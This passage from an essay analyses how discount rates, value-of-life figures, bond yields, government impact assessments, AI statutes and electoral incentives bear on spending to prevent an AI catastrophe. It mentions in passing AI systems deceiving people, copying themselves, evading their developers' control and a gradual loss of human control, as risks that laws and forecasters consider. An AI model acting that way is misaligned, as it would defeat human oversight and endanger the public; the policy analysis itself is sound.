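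The panel's median of 2050 may well be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the past 18 months of progress and found that experts had underestimated it, and that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it even more. In late 2024, the median AI researcher in a large survey expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem as important as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. In 2025, a quarter of the experts in another survey gave this only a 30% chance of happening by 2040, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Todd writes that AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026. But mathematics is unusually easy to check, and Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, which most forecasters predicted correctly.

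If a catastrophe would otherwise come in 2028, even a 7% discount rate reduces the value of preventing it by only about 13%. If it would come in 2050, about 49% of that value remains at a 3% rate and 20% at 7%. The discount rate therefore matters more to an official who accepts the later date, though it still changes the result less than the disagreement about the risk does.

### What the discount rate still decides

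An earlier catastrophe does not give future generations more weight relative to people alive now. Suppose humanity becomes extinct in ten years. About eight billion people die, and at a 3% discount rate the births that never happen count as much as another 3.3 billion deaths at that date. Discounting both losses back to today reduces each by a further 26%, so future people add about 40% to the loss from the deaths, whether extinction comes in ten years or in a hundred.

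At a 7% discount rate, people who would have been born after the extinction add only 18%. At 3%, most of their discounted total comes from people who would have been born fairly soon, with about three-fifths from births within 30 years of the extinction and 95% from births within a century.

The discount rate matters more if people lose control to AI gradually. Companies and governments might hand over one decision after another, without any single disaster. If the worst harm came after 80 years, preventing it would be worth about 9% of its undiscounted value at a 3% discount rate, but only 0.4% at 7%. That 21-fold difference is as large as many disagreements about the risk. Analysts discount a harm from the date when people suffer it, even if the last chance to prevent it came decades earlier. So a policy in 2035 that kept AI systems under human control could look nearly worthless because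 most of the people it protected would live after 2100.

Some political harm could arrive sooner. Eight of the world's ten largest economies are democracies, and the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel sees roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Forecasters who expected more such cases argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. Discounting at 3% a year reduces the value of a benefit in 2040 by only about a third, so putting a money value on political freedom is the harder problem.

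Discounting also affects whether to act now or later. Suppose a safety programme costs $1 billion whenever it starts. Waiting five years lowers the present value of the cost by $137 million at a 3% discount rate, or $287 million at 7%, but leaves people unprotected in the meantime. If the programme cuts each American's yearly risk of death by one in a million, each year of protection is worth about $4.7 billion at the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life (VSL). Five years of protection are worth around $20 billion, so waiting loses far more than it saves at either rate.

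The discount rate changes the decision only if the programme is much less effective. If the yearly cut in risk were one in 100 million, five years of protection would be worth about $200 million at 7% and $220 million at 3%. The government should wait if it discounts at 7% and start now if it discounts at 3%. This assumes the programme would work equally well later. Researchers may learn how to spend the money better, which is a good reason to wait. But if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, a delayed programme would start after the most dangerous period had begun.

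### If AI makes people much richer

All these calculations use ordinary discount rates, but AI could make the economy grow much faster. The Ramsey rule, which adds pure time preference to growth multiplied by μ, then gives a much higher rate. With the British review's values of 0.5% for pure time preference and 1.25 for μ, growth of 10% a year gives:

r = 0.5% + (1.25 × 10%) = 13%

A benefit ten years away then keeps about 29% of its value, compared with 74% at 3%.

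But after ten years of such growth, people will be 2.6 times as rich and will pay more to stay alive. If the VSL rises in proportion to income, saving a life in ten years is worth 2.6 times as much in that year's money, and the two effects largely cancel:

0.29 × 2.6 ≈ 0.76

The benefit keeps about 76% of its value, slightly more than at an ordinary rate of 3% with a fixed VSL. The result depends heavily on how fast the VSL rises:

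| How the VSL changes while incomes grow 10% a year | Share of value kept after ten years |
|---|---|
| Stays at today's level | 29% |
| Rises 5% a year | 48% |
| Rises 10% a year, in proportion to income | 76% |
| Rises as fast as an extra dollar loses value | 95% |

The last row assumes that people value life itself as much as before. The VSL therefore rises by exactly as much as the dollar's value falls, so future lives are discounted only for pure time preference. An analyst who raises the discount rate because AI will make people rich, but leaves the VSL unchanged, ignores that richer people would pay more to reduce their risk of death.

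*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models how much consumption a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would give up to avoid extinction from AI. A more impatient planner would give up less, but faster AI-driven growth raises the amount because humanity then has more to lose. In some cases, particularly when impatience is low and growth is high, the planner would give up a substantial share of consumption even when the long-run risk seems almost negligible.

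The AI systems most likely to cause a catastrophe are also the ones most likely to cause an economic boom, so an analyst who doesn't know how fast the economy will grow could go wrong by averaging over slow and fast growth. If the danger arises only in the fast-growth case, the analyst should use the discount rate and the value of a statistical life (VSL) from that case.

### What interest rates suggest about AI

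Investors have money at stake in the same question, so bond prices might reveal what they expect. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise sharply if investors expect AI either to transform the economy or to kill everyone.

1. If people expect to be much richer, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow.
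2. If people expect to die, they also have less reason to save.
3. In both cases there is less money to lend, so borrowers have to pay more for it.

They use the Ramsey rule to show how large the effect could be. With pure time preference of 1% and μ equal to 1, growth of 1% a year implies a real interest rate of 2%, while growth of 30%, their benchmark for transformative AI, implies 31%. They prefer interest rates to share prices as a signal because a boom and a catastrophe could push share prices in opposite directions.

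Earlier research often found a weak or even negative link between growth and real interest rates. Chow and colleagues attribute this partly to poor measures of expected inflation. They measure real rates using bonds whose payments rise with inflation and, for a wider group of 89 countries, by subtracting professional inflation forecasts from ordinary bond yields. In their data, higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates.

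When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in an online post, real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or markets were badly wrong. If markets are wrong, governments and donors who expect AI soon can borrow cheaply and spend the money on safety now. The real rates that OMB published for 2026, which follow the Treasury's borrowing costs, are still far below 31%, ranging from 1.1% to 2.0%.

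Low interest rates are stronger evidence against belief in a high near-term risk of extinction than against belief in a smaller one. A 10% chance of extinction over a decade is about 1% a year, and would add only about one percentage point to interest rates, which other influences on bonds could easily obscure. Williams's figure of 70% over three years is about 33% a year. A lender who expected only a two-thirds chance of surviving the year to collect would need about 50% interest to break even. Investors as a group clearly don't believe Williams's figure, but they might believe something close to Hubinger's estimate.

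Chow and colleagues describe several cases in which their prediction that faster growth raises interest rates would fail. If AI makes future incomes more uncertain, people may save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. If people care mainly about how they compare with their neighbours, a boom that enriches everybody gives them no reason to borrow. New goods could also keep extra money valuable to people who are already rich. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a related objection, that growth can take different forms and faster growth need not raise rates.

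The link between extinction and interest rates is more robust in these models, but people may not behave that way. Someone who fears extinction might plan for the world in which she survives, since her savings are useful only there. This explains why she would keep some savings, but not why she would save as much as before, when each dollar saved is now less likely to benefit her.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) gives another reason to expect high rates. In its model, a household's wealth when transformative AI arrives determines how much automated labour it controls, so households compete for wealth beforehand. One-year interest rates reach 10% to 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition.

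Bond yields have moved in the opposite direction. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading AI companies released major models. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI sooner.

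In a standard model, the average fall would mean either that investors expected annual consumption growth to be about 0.05 percentage points lower, or that they thought the annual probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or an economy without scarcity) had fallen by about 0.1 percentage points. Either would be an odd response to news of faster AI progress, so Andrews and Farboodi consider other explanations. AI may shift wealth away from the households that buy safe bonds, give more money to rich people who save a lot, or improve the government's finances, making its debt safer. They cannot tell which is right. Their results suggest that investors take AI seriously, but make it much harder to treat low interest rates as evidence that investors expect nothing dramatic to happen.

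If Chow and colleagues are right, investors' fear of extinction would also distort policy in a government that based its discount rate on bond yields. If that fear pushed real interest rates up to 10%, the government would discount the benefits of preventing extinction more heavily because the danger had grown. The old British allowance for catastrophe had the same flaw.

### Which arguments survive

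Discounting defeats the version of the future-generations argument that relies on 50 quadrillion lives. At a 3% discount rate, an official who counted all those lives would value preventing extinction only about 40% more than one who counted only the deaths in the catastrophe. A more modest version survives, based on the children and grandchildren whom people alive today would otherwise have. It can justify somewhat more spending than the present-lives argument, but far smaller sacrifices than the full 50 quadrillion lives would seem to justify. Philosophers who reject pure time preference can still hold the original argument, but they cannot make it within an official analysis that discounts lives at 3% or 7%.

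The present-lives argument holds if the catastrophe would be sudden and could come within the next few decades. Shulman and Thornley base their calculation on the next ten years, and Jones considers risks over 5 and 20 years. Raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% reduces the value of a benefit 20 years away by only about half. A policy that barely passes a cost-benefit test at 3% may fail at 7%, but one whose undiscounted benefits are ten times its cost passes at 7% even if those benefits take 30 years to arrive. The present-lives argument is much weaker for a catastrophe late in the century, when most people now alive will have died of other causes, and for a slow loss of control that does its worst harm after they have died.

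## What governments have counted when writing AI rules

Governments that propose AI rules usually publish their reasons, and for large rules they also estimate costs and benefits. In four proposals from Europe and the United States between 2021 and 2025, officials estimated how much work or money the rules would require from companies, or how much a change would save them. They did not estimate the value of preventing a catastrophe or base their arguments on people who might otherwise never exist.

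### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. When the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published the first version of the act in April 2021, it included an impact assessment that compared five options, from a voluntary label to binding rules for every AI system.

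To estimate costs, the European Commission multiplied the hours it expected a typical company to need for each new task by an average wage. For a system that costs €170,000 to develop, this came to €6,000 to €7,000 for compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 where an outside body had to check the system. The Commission assumed that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put the total cost of compliance at €100 million to €500 million by 2025. That total left out what users of the systems would spend on human oversight, about €5,000 to €8,000 a year for each one.

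The benefits had no such figures. A table attached to the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) lists "Fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights" as "Not quantifiable". A note defines this as impossible to calculate, as with the economic value of avoiding violations of fundamental rights. Greater trust in AI is in a different category, for benefits that the Commission could in theory have calculated with far more data or many assumptions.

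Fundamental rights are hard to price, but safety can already be priced using the value of a statistical life (VSL). The Commission had no estimate of how many deaths its rules would prevent, but that is a shortage of data, so safety belonged in the milder category with trust.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, rejected the first draft after a meeting in December 2020. It asked, among other things, whether fixed costs would keep small companies out of the market. It approved the second draft in March 2021 but still complained that the cost figures lacked clear sources. The Board did not ask for a money value on the benefits in either opinion. Officials who expect reviewers to question their cost estimates have good reason to focus on them.

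The Commission had estimated costs in euros but not benefits, so it rated its options with plus signs. Rules for all AI systems got the best rating for protecting people but would have cost about €3 billion in 2025, plus €1 billion to €3 billion for checks. The Commission chose binding rules for high-risk systems and voluntary codes for the rest. This was sensible if most AI systems pose little danger, but the Commission could not calculate whether the extra protection from covering all systems was worth the extra money.

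In its assessment, the Commission was willing to cite a speculative economic benefit, an estimate by the European Parliament's researchers that a common EU framework could add €294.9 billion to GDP and 4.6 million jobs by 2030. An estimate of deaths avoided would also have required highly uncertain assumptions.

The executive summary describes benefits for citizens, AI companies, businesses that use AI, and public administrations, but does not mention future generations or human extinction. The Commission considered making environmental and social well-being a legal requirement, which might have covered some long-term effects, but rejected the idea as too vague. Lawmakers added the rules for the most capable general-purpose models during later negotiations, so the 2021 estimates do not cover the part of the act most relevant to a catastrophe.

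### The American reporting proposal

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers of very large AI models report to it every quarter (Federal Register, 2024). A company would have to report if it used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, or planned to within six months. It would then answer questions about its security and its safety tests, including tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could copy itself.

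This proposal dealt with catastrophic dangers much more directly than the European assessment. The bureau's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" includes models that could help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or that could evade human control by deceiving people.

The bureau estimated that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports, and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. It gave no dollar value for those hours or for any benefit, although the proposal was a significant regulatory action under Executive Order 12866.

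The bureau based its case on national defence. It argued that the armed forces would need reliable AI models that were secure against attack, and that the government had to prepare for adversaries who used AI to develop weapons. It did not mention future generations. Its legal authority helps explain why. The bureau was using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that support national defence. An agency that relies on a defence statute gains nothing by appealing to the interests of people in the distant future, and doing so could make its rule easier to challenge in court.

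An official who privately cared most about the distant future would therefore have had reason to write much the same proposal. Documents like this are good evidence of which arguments officials find useful, but weak evidence of what they believe.

President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before the bureau had made the rule final.

### California's rules on automated decisions

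California requires a full economic assessment when a regulation's impact exceeds $50 million, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic Impact Statement*. The agency's draft rules easily exceeded that threshold. They covered cybersecurity audits, privacy risk assessments, and automated decisions on matters such as jobs and loans.

Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, estimated that the whole package would cost businesses $3.5 billion in its first year. The rules on automated decisions accounted for $835 million of this and would cost $125 million to $250 million a year afterwards. They also modeled the package's effect on the state's economy and projected a first-year loss of $31 billion in investment and 98,000 jobs, followed by a recovery.

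The economists did put a money value on reducing cybercrime. Victims report their losses to the FBI, so the economists could estimate how much the audits and risk assessments would save by reducing seven types of crime, including identity theft and ransomware. They had no such data for automated decisions, so they wrote instead that the rules would reduce discrimination in hiring and lending, and might improve the health of people who would otherwise suffer from it.

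This suggests that the gap between costs and benefits is partly due to missing records. Companies know what they pay their staff and fraud victims know what they lost, but a rejected job applicant rarely learns that an algorithm treated her unfairly, and there are no records of a catastrophe that has never happened.

Behnke and colleagues write that the rules would help "current and future Californians" to exercise their privacy rights. But they count the people affected using the state's April 2024 population of 39,128,162, so the total does not include future Californians. Their economic model runs only to 2036. The phrase "future Californians" probably refers to people who will be born in or move to the state with or without the rules.

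The rules took effect on January 1, 2026, according to FPF (2025), a privacy think tank. The agency had narrowed them by then, so the final costs should be lower than the estimates for the draft.

### The proposal to delay Europe's high-risk rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act, including a delay to the rules for high-risk systems. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) estimates that the package could save about €297 million to €433 million. Niestadt (2026), in a briefing for the European Parliament also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives two parts of a similar estimate. Companies would save €222.75 million from no longer having a duty to teach their staff about AI, and between €68 million and €204 million from the later start of the high-risk rules.

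The European Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the changes technical and saw no real policy alternatives to compare. In its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), it also maintained that the changes would preserve the same protection for fundamental rights. But some of the rules could start 16 months later than planned, and people would go without their protection during the delay.

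The harm that the rules would have prevented in those months was given no money value in 2021 or 2025, so the official figures show the delay as a saving with no cost to set against it. A later government could count the weakening of any safety law the same way if nobody had put a money value on the law's benefits.

According to an evidence report for the UK government, most analyses of AI regulation, including the study that supported the EU's 2021 assessment, concentrate on compliance costs. The report describes this as an important first step that misses wider effects, such as those on consumers' trust.

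### Break-even analysis

Officials can deal with a benefit they cannot measure by calculating how large it would have to be. Circular A-4 recommends this method, break-even analysis, to US agencies, and the Department of Homeland Security has used it for rules against terrorism because nobody can give a reliable probability of an attack. When the benefit is fewer deaths, the formula is:

deaths to avert each year = yearly cost ÷ VSL

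At a VSL of $10 million, a rule that costs $1 billion a year breaks even if it averts 100 expected deaths a year. Because these are expected deaths, a small cut in the chance of a huge disaster can be enough:

| Americans the disaster would kill | Cut in its yearly probability needed to avert 100 expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 33 million | 1 in 330,000 |
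| 330 million | 1 in 3.3 million |

The calculation counts only deaths among people living in the United States, so it works under the 2003 rules on standing and doesn't require taking a position on people who might never be born.

Officials could have done something similar for all four proposals. The table below assumes that an hour of a company's time costs $200 and that a statistical life is worth $10 million in the United States and €5 million in Europe. The hourly cost and the European value are illustrative.

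| Proposal | Cost or saving | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk AI | Up to €600 million a year, including checks | 120 deaths averted a year |
| US reports on large models | $1 million a year | One death averted every ten years |
| California's draft rules on automated decisions | $835 million in the first year, then $125–250 million | A benefit worth $21 to each resident in the first year, then $3–6 |
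| Delay to the EU's high-risk rules | Saves €68–204 million | 14 to 41 extra deaths |

The reporting proposal needs by far the smallest benefit to justify its cost. If quarterly reports would help prevent even one death a decade, they would be worth the paperwork, provided the estimate of 5,000 hours is about right. The method also works for benefits other than survival. Using California's figures, most people could say whether protection from unfair automated decisions is worth $21 to them, though they might overstate its value in a survey.

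One objection to break-even analysis is that it makes rules too easy to justify. If a disaster could kill all 330 million Americans, a rule costing $1 billion a year needs to lower the disaster's probability by only 1 in 3.3 million to break even, and almost any agency could claim a reduction that small for almost any rule. Two agencies could use the same calculation to defend rules that work against each other.

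An agency can partly answer this by comparing the risk reduction a rule needs to break even with the total risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's slow-progress figure of 0.08% by 2030 is roughly 1 in 5,000 a year. If such a disaster killed 10% of Americans, a $1 billion rule would have to remove about 1.5% of the danger to break even. The agency should then explain how the rule would do that. If agencies claimed a 1.5% reduction in the same danger for each of 100 rules, the claims would add up to more than the whole danger, so somebody also has to check them against each other.

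Break-even analysis makes disagreement about a rule more precise, though it cannot show whether the rule will work. A critic of the reporting proposal would have to argue either that it prevents less than one death in ten years or that it costs far more than $1 million a year.

### How AI statutes define a catastrophe

Legislators face no general cost-benefit test, but they still have to decide which harms an AI law is about. Several have done so by naming a number of casualties or an amount of damage:

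| Text | People harmed | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no number | $500 million |
| California's SB 53, signed in 2025 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed in June 2025 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | $1 billion |
| EU AI Act, definition of a "serious incident" | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | No amount |

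California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic only if the harm would come from a single incident in which a model helps to create or release a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. The original text of New York's bill was similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of California's law.

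If these thresholds were valuations, each death or serious injury would be equivalent to $20 million of damage under SB 53 and $10 million under New York's original bill. The New York figure is about the same as an ordinary VSL. But the numbers are probably round figures. They determine when a legal duty applies, and legislators did not need to calculate the value of avoiding the harm to set them.

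Neither state's threshold depends on a claim about future generations. A legislator who fears a cyberattack that kills 60 people can vote for the same bill as one who fears human extinction, which makes a majority easier to find. But the thresholds also give no extra weight to the worst outcomes, because a risk to 60 people and a risk to everyone both count as catastrophic.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes some losses that matter greatly to longtermists. One example is a gradual loss of control to AI, with no single incident and no casualties. The statute does mention models that evade control, but the risk counts as catastrophic only if the evasion could also lead to more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

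The main proposals in Congress in late 2026 are the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The new regulator would probably have to do a cost-benefit analysis for its larger rules. Its analysts would then need to work out how to value preventing a catastrophe, a problem the Commission avoided in 2021.

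The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Liability can deter a company from causing a disaster if people are left to sue it, but it is a poor deterrent against extinction, which would leave no claimants or courts. It cannot compensate people who are never born.

### National risk assessments

Governments also assess dangers without proposing a particular rule. The UK's National Risk Register takes a reasonable worst-case scenario for each danger and scores its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. In the 2023 edition, the highest category for deaths begins at just over 1,000. This scale helps with planning ambulances and hospital beds, but it gives the same score for deaths to a disaster that kills 2,000 people and one that kills everyone in Britain. The register classes AI as a chronic risk, one that builds up over time, and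 gives it no score.

In the United States, FEMA's National Risk Index converts deaths into dollars using a value of a statistical life (VSL). The index covers 18 natural hazards with long records of losses, including earthquakes, floods and hurricanes, but it doesn't cover AI.

In December 2022, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a defence bill. The act directs the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA to assess global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years, including those from nuclear war, severe pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and new technologies. It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide, and existential risk as the potential for human extinction.

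This wording is unusually close to the language of longtermism for a federal statute. The definition of existential risk is narrower than Toby Ord's because it leaves out permanent losses that humanity survives. But Congress named extinction separately, which the state AI laws do not do, so the assessment can at least distinguish extinction from a very large disaster.

The rest of the act is about people who would be alive when a catastrophe happened. It calls for a plan to provide civilians with food, water, shelter, health care and other basic needs afterwards. A government can write that plan, or a 30-year assessment, without taking a view on people who might live in a million years.

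The research organisation RAND carried out the assessment for the department and published it in October 2024. RAND examined AI alongside five other threats and concluded that human activity was increasing the overall risk and would probably continue to do so over the next decade. It treated AI partly as something that could make other dangers worse, for example by helping someone create a pathogen. Officials could use such findings in a break-even analysis, but the act does not require them to compare a policy's cost with the risk it would reduce.

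### Official texts that mention future generations

Some of the legal texts behind AI policy mention future generations. The preamble to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights states that enjoying the Charter's rights brings duties to other people, "to the human community and to future generations". Lawmakers wrote the AI Act partly to protect those rights. The European Commission's 2025 proposal lists the rights that the act should promote, including human dignity, privacy, non-discrimination, the rights of the child and a high level of environmental protection, all of which come from the Charter's articles. The duty to future generations is in the preamble, which can guide how judges read the articles but gives nobody a separate right to enforce. The UN's Declaration on Future Generations (2024) is not legally binding either.

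American environmental law shows that a reference to future generations can have some legal effect without deciding the outcome. The National Environmental Policy Act describes each generation as "trustee of the environment for succeeding generations". It requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions, and courts can stop a project if the agency has not studied them properly. But the Supreme Court has held that the act controls only procedure, so an agency that has studied the harm its project would do to later generations may still approve it.

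## Election cycles and the incentive to prepare for disasters

The laws described so far let officials give later generations little weight, and elections often encourage them to do so. A politician's electoral horizon is the period whose results she expects voters to judge her on, and it often ends at the next election. In the United States, the next election is at most two years away for a member of the House, four for a president and six for a senator.

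Complaints about short-term politics often mix up three mechanisms:

- Voters may be impatient and care less about a benefit because it comes later.
- Voters may want protection but fail to notice a disaster that did not happen, so nobody gets credit for preventing it.
- The politician who raises the taxes may have left office by the time the protection proves useful, so a successor gets the credit.

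A simple formula shows how the last two work. If a government prevents a disaster, it can expect to gain:

votes gained = p × v × G

Here p is the chance that the disaster would otherwise have struck before the election, v is the chance that voters notice and credit the government, and G is the share of the vote that this credit is worth. Suppose a flood has a 2% chance of striking each year, so p is about 8% over a four-year term. If v is 1 in 4 and G is 5 percentage points, flood defences gain the government 0.1 points. If the taxes to build them lose it more than 0.1 points, it loses votes overall. The gain would rise to about 0.4 points if the term were 20 years, or if the term stayed at four years but voters always noticed and credited the government.

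Voters could also reward a government for building flood defences before a flood tests them. In that case, it matters how patient voters are and whether they believe the defences will work.

### Relief and preparedness in American elections

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares federal disaster spending with votes for the president's party in about 3,100 US counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, allowing for each county's usual voting habits and the national result. It separates relief, which is spending after a disaster, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, which is spending beforehand, such as on flood control.

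Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.8 percentage points there, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending brought no detectable gain. The top of the 95% range for its effect is only about a seventh of the estimate for relief, so any reward was probably small.

Healy and Malhotra then estimated what preparedness was worth:

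1. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%.
2. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent.
3. Flood defences wear out, and the money could have earned interest elsewhere. With an allowance for both, the savings over all future cycles come to about $15 for each dollar.

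The 95% range for the saving in a single cycle runs from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar spent, so the $15 is only a rough estimate. It is also an average over the projects that governments chose, and the next project would probably save less. But preparedness looks worth the money even at the bottom of the range. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness, compared with $3.05 billion on relief.

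Tests of why voters ignored disaster preparedness count against some of the usual explanations. Voters gave preparedness projects no more credit when they began and ended within one presidential term, so losing credit to a successor cannot fully explain the result. Relief in the year before an election earned about as much credit as relief spread over three years, which suggests that voters were not simply forgetting. Larger preparedness projects did no better than small ones. Voters did reward relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. Almost no preparedness money went to individuals, so these data cannot show whether voters would have rewarded preparedness spending paid that way.

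A president can still miss out on credit for a programme that outlasts his term. Under Project Impact, the Clinton administration gave 57 communities grants of up to $1 million to prepare for disasters. The programme was later credited with limiting damage from an earthquake near Seattle in February 2001, about five weeks after Clinton left office. The Bush administration cancelled it on the day of the earthquake. The Democrats' vote had already risen 1.9% more in Project Impact counties than elsewhere between 1996 and 2000, but Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive because those counties may have differed in other ways.

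A disaster can make people value preparation, at least for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, although many lived far from the levees the bonds would pay for. In New Orleans itself, 30% of residents put flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding in late 2006. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named them as the top concern. The two questions differed, but the drop is too large for that to explain all of it.

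### Impatience or distrust

Healy and Malhotra's voting data could not show what voters were thinking. The political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews used an experiment to find out whether people discount later benefits or doubt that they will arrive. In *Does Timing Matter?* (2008), 1,067 Americans read about a plan to rescue Social Security, the public pension system, with small immediate tax rises and benefit cuts that would avoid larger ones later. Jacobs and Matthews randomly varied whether the larger losses would otherwise begin in 5, 10 or 40 years.

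On a scale from 0 to 1, support was 0.10 lower when the benefit was 40 years away than when it was 5 years away. About half of that drop came between 5 and 10 years. The full drop was about as large as the difference in support associated with having a college degree, so people still gave weight to benefits 40 years away.

The effect of delay depended on trust in government. Among people who thought the government wasted a lot of tax money, moving the benefit from 5 to 40 years away lowered willingness to pay by 18 points out of 100. Among people with more confidence in how the government spends money, delay made no detectable difference. Impatience should reduce willingness to pay in both groups, so this result suggests that the less trusting group doubted the benefit would arrive.

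The evidence for this is weaker than the 18-point gap suggests. Jacobs and Matthews could randomly assign the delay but not the trust, and trusting people may differ in other ways. The clearest result also appeared with only one of three questions about trust, one of three measures of support, and the half of the design that gave no reassurance about the plan. Across enough combinations, some strong results will appear by chance. The published version, *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), added a second wave of interviews and reached the same conclusion. It found little sign of impatience and attributed much of the discounting to uncertainty about whether policies would work and whether politicians would keep their commitments. In a later experiment in Finland, people only slightly preferred quicker rewards, but political trust made no difference to that preference.

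If distrust is the problem, a government might win support by making its promises more credible. Jacobs and Matthews (2015), in *Why citizens don’t like paying for public goods*, tested this with a proposal to raise the petrol tax to repair roads. Support was a third higher when local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers, rather than Congress, would manage the money. In further experiments, putting the revenue in a separate trust fund also raised support, but handing the decisions to unelected, non-partisan officials had little effect.

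### Surveys that find strong support for prevention

Later research suggests that voters do want disaster prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, 69% said the government should put prevention first, and 20% said relief. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also chose prevention. The preference held when people were given arguments for relief, and people gave hypothetical governors more credit for spending on prevention than on relief.

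Other surveys have found a milder version of the same result. When Bechtel and Mannino asked Americans to divide $100 million between the two purposes, the median answer was 48% for preparedness, a far larger share than the federal government gives it.

Survey respondents can favour prevention without paying for it. Gilens and colleagues therefore told respondents that more spending might require higher taxes, and also looked at real votes. State and local ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures. These votes are better evidence than survey answers, though politicians may put such measures on the ballot only when they expect them to pass.

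The two sets of findings are compatible if voters want prevention but do not know who provides it. A survey that describes a governor's record gives people information voters usually lack. Relief follows a disaster that is already in the news, while a strengthened levee attracts little attention. Politicians may also misread the public. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, legislators are more willing to spend on relief even though voters want more money for both. A legislator who thinks nobody cares about prevention has no reason to advertise it, so voters do not hear about it.

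Researchers also do not fully agree on whether disaster relief wins votes. Bechtel and Hainmueller found that aid after the 2002 floods in Germany raised the governing party's vote by about seven percentage points in the affected areas. But Taheri Hosseinkhani (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters*, describes the wider literature as deeply divided, because some studies find that voters punish incumbents for the damage. The evidence that voters don't notice successful preparation is stronger than the evidence that they are impatient.

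### A danger within one or two terms

Short electoral horizons are a good explanation for why politicians neglect a flood in 2090, but a poor one for why they neglect an AI catastrophe that could come within one or two terms. Some of the forecasters discussed earlier expect AI to surpass human researchers in 2027, before the next presidential election. A politician who shared that view would want to prevent a disaster before the 2028 election even if she cared only about being re-elected, and the risk to her own life would give her a stronger motive.

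Many politicians probably do not share that view. Even assuming rapid progress, the expert panel's median forecast was only a 1% chance of a catastrophe by 2030. But doubt about the risk cannot explain everything, because governments spend money preparing for other dangers that are unlikely to occur in any one term.

In the formula above, an early danger raises p but not v. If voters never notice that a catastrophe failed to happen, v is zero, and so is the reward, even when p is 70%. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, voters could picture the next hijacking and see the guards at the airport, but most people cannot picture an AI system escaping human control, and the public sees little of safety research. A smaller AI disaster might change this, as Hurricane Katrina did for levees, though perhaps only for a couple of years.

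Politicians also have a strong incentive to wait for other governments to act, because a country that slows down its AI companies bears most of the cost while the whole world shares the safety. The mismatch is greater for a single state, since Californians are only about 0.5% of the people whom a worldwide disaster would threaten. Each government also fears that a rival will move ahead if it acts alone. This incentive is not decisive, however. California passed its law on catastrophic AI risks in 2025 without waiting for Congress, which had still not passed any of its main AI bills in early December 2026.

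Costs and benefits are uneven within a country too. A rule on advanced AI may cost a few companies a great deal while giving everyone else a benefit they can't see, so the companies have more reason to organise than the public does.

### AI bills and campaign money in 2025 and 2026

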